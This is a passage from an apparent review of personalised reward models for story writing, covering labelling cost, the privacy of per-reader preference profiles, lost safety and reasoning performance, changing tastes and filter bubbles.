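Reading time may be the largest obstacle. In the comparison by Dong, Hu and colleagues, the best method for new users needed 30 to 300 comparisons from each simulated user. At half an hour per comparison, as in Gurung and Lapata's test of novel chapters, that would take 15 to 150 hours, whereas comparing 30 pairs of jokes would take a few minutes. Poddar and colleagues halved the number of questions needed in a simulated robot task by choosing those whose answers would reveal most about z. *StoryLens* (2026), which rewrites stories for particular readers, also cites the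 cost of labelling long stories as a reason to learn a reward model.

Personal models are less private than anonymous pooling. A record of someone's choices in fiction could reveal their politics, sexuality or state of mind. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts variational preference learning so that the estimate of each user's taste, z, is local to that user. This reduces the need to collect everyone's choices in one place, but z also needs protection because it is a profile of the reader.

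Training a reward model on personal preferences can damage its other abilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues found that a reward model's performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% after training on some simulated users' preferences. Performance stayed largely stable after training on the preferences of real people who rated summaries, which differed less.

Readers' tastes also change. PerSE assumes that a person's preferences stay the same across their past reviews, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Someone who has tired of detective stories may keep getting them because most of their recorded choices are old. Giving recent choices more weight helps, but it leaves fewer labels to average out random inconsistency in the reader's choices.

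A personal model may also give people only what they already like. Both Dong, Hu and colleagues and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues warn of filter bubbles or echo chambers, which is partly why the latter keep their sets of reward functions small. If a system wrongly stops offering stories with ambiguous endings after a reader rejects two, it collects no evidence that could correct the mistake. Strong optimisation makes this worse, because a writer model trained for one reader can also become repetitive. Developers could use a reward function other than the reader's own for one story in five, which would also help them notice when the reader's taste has changed.
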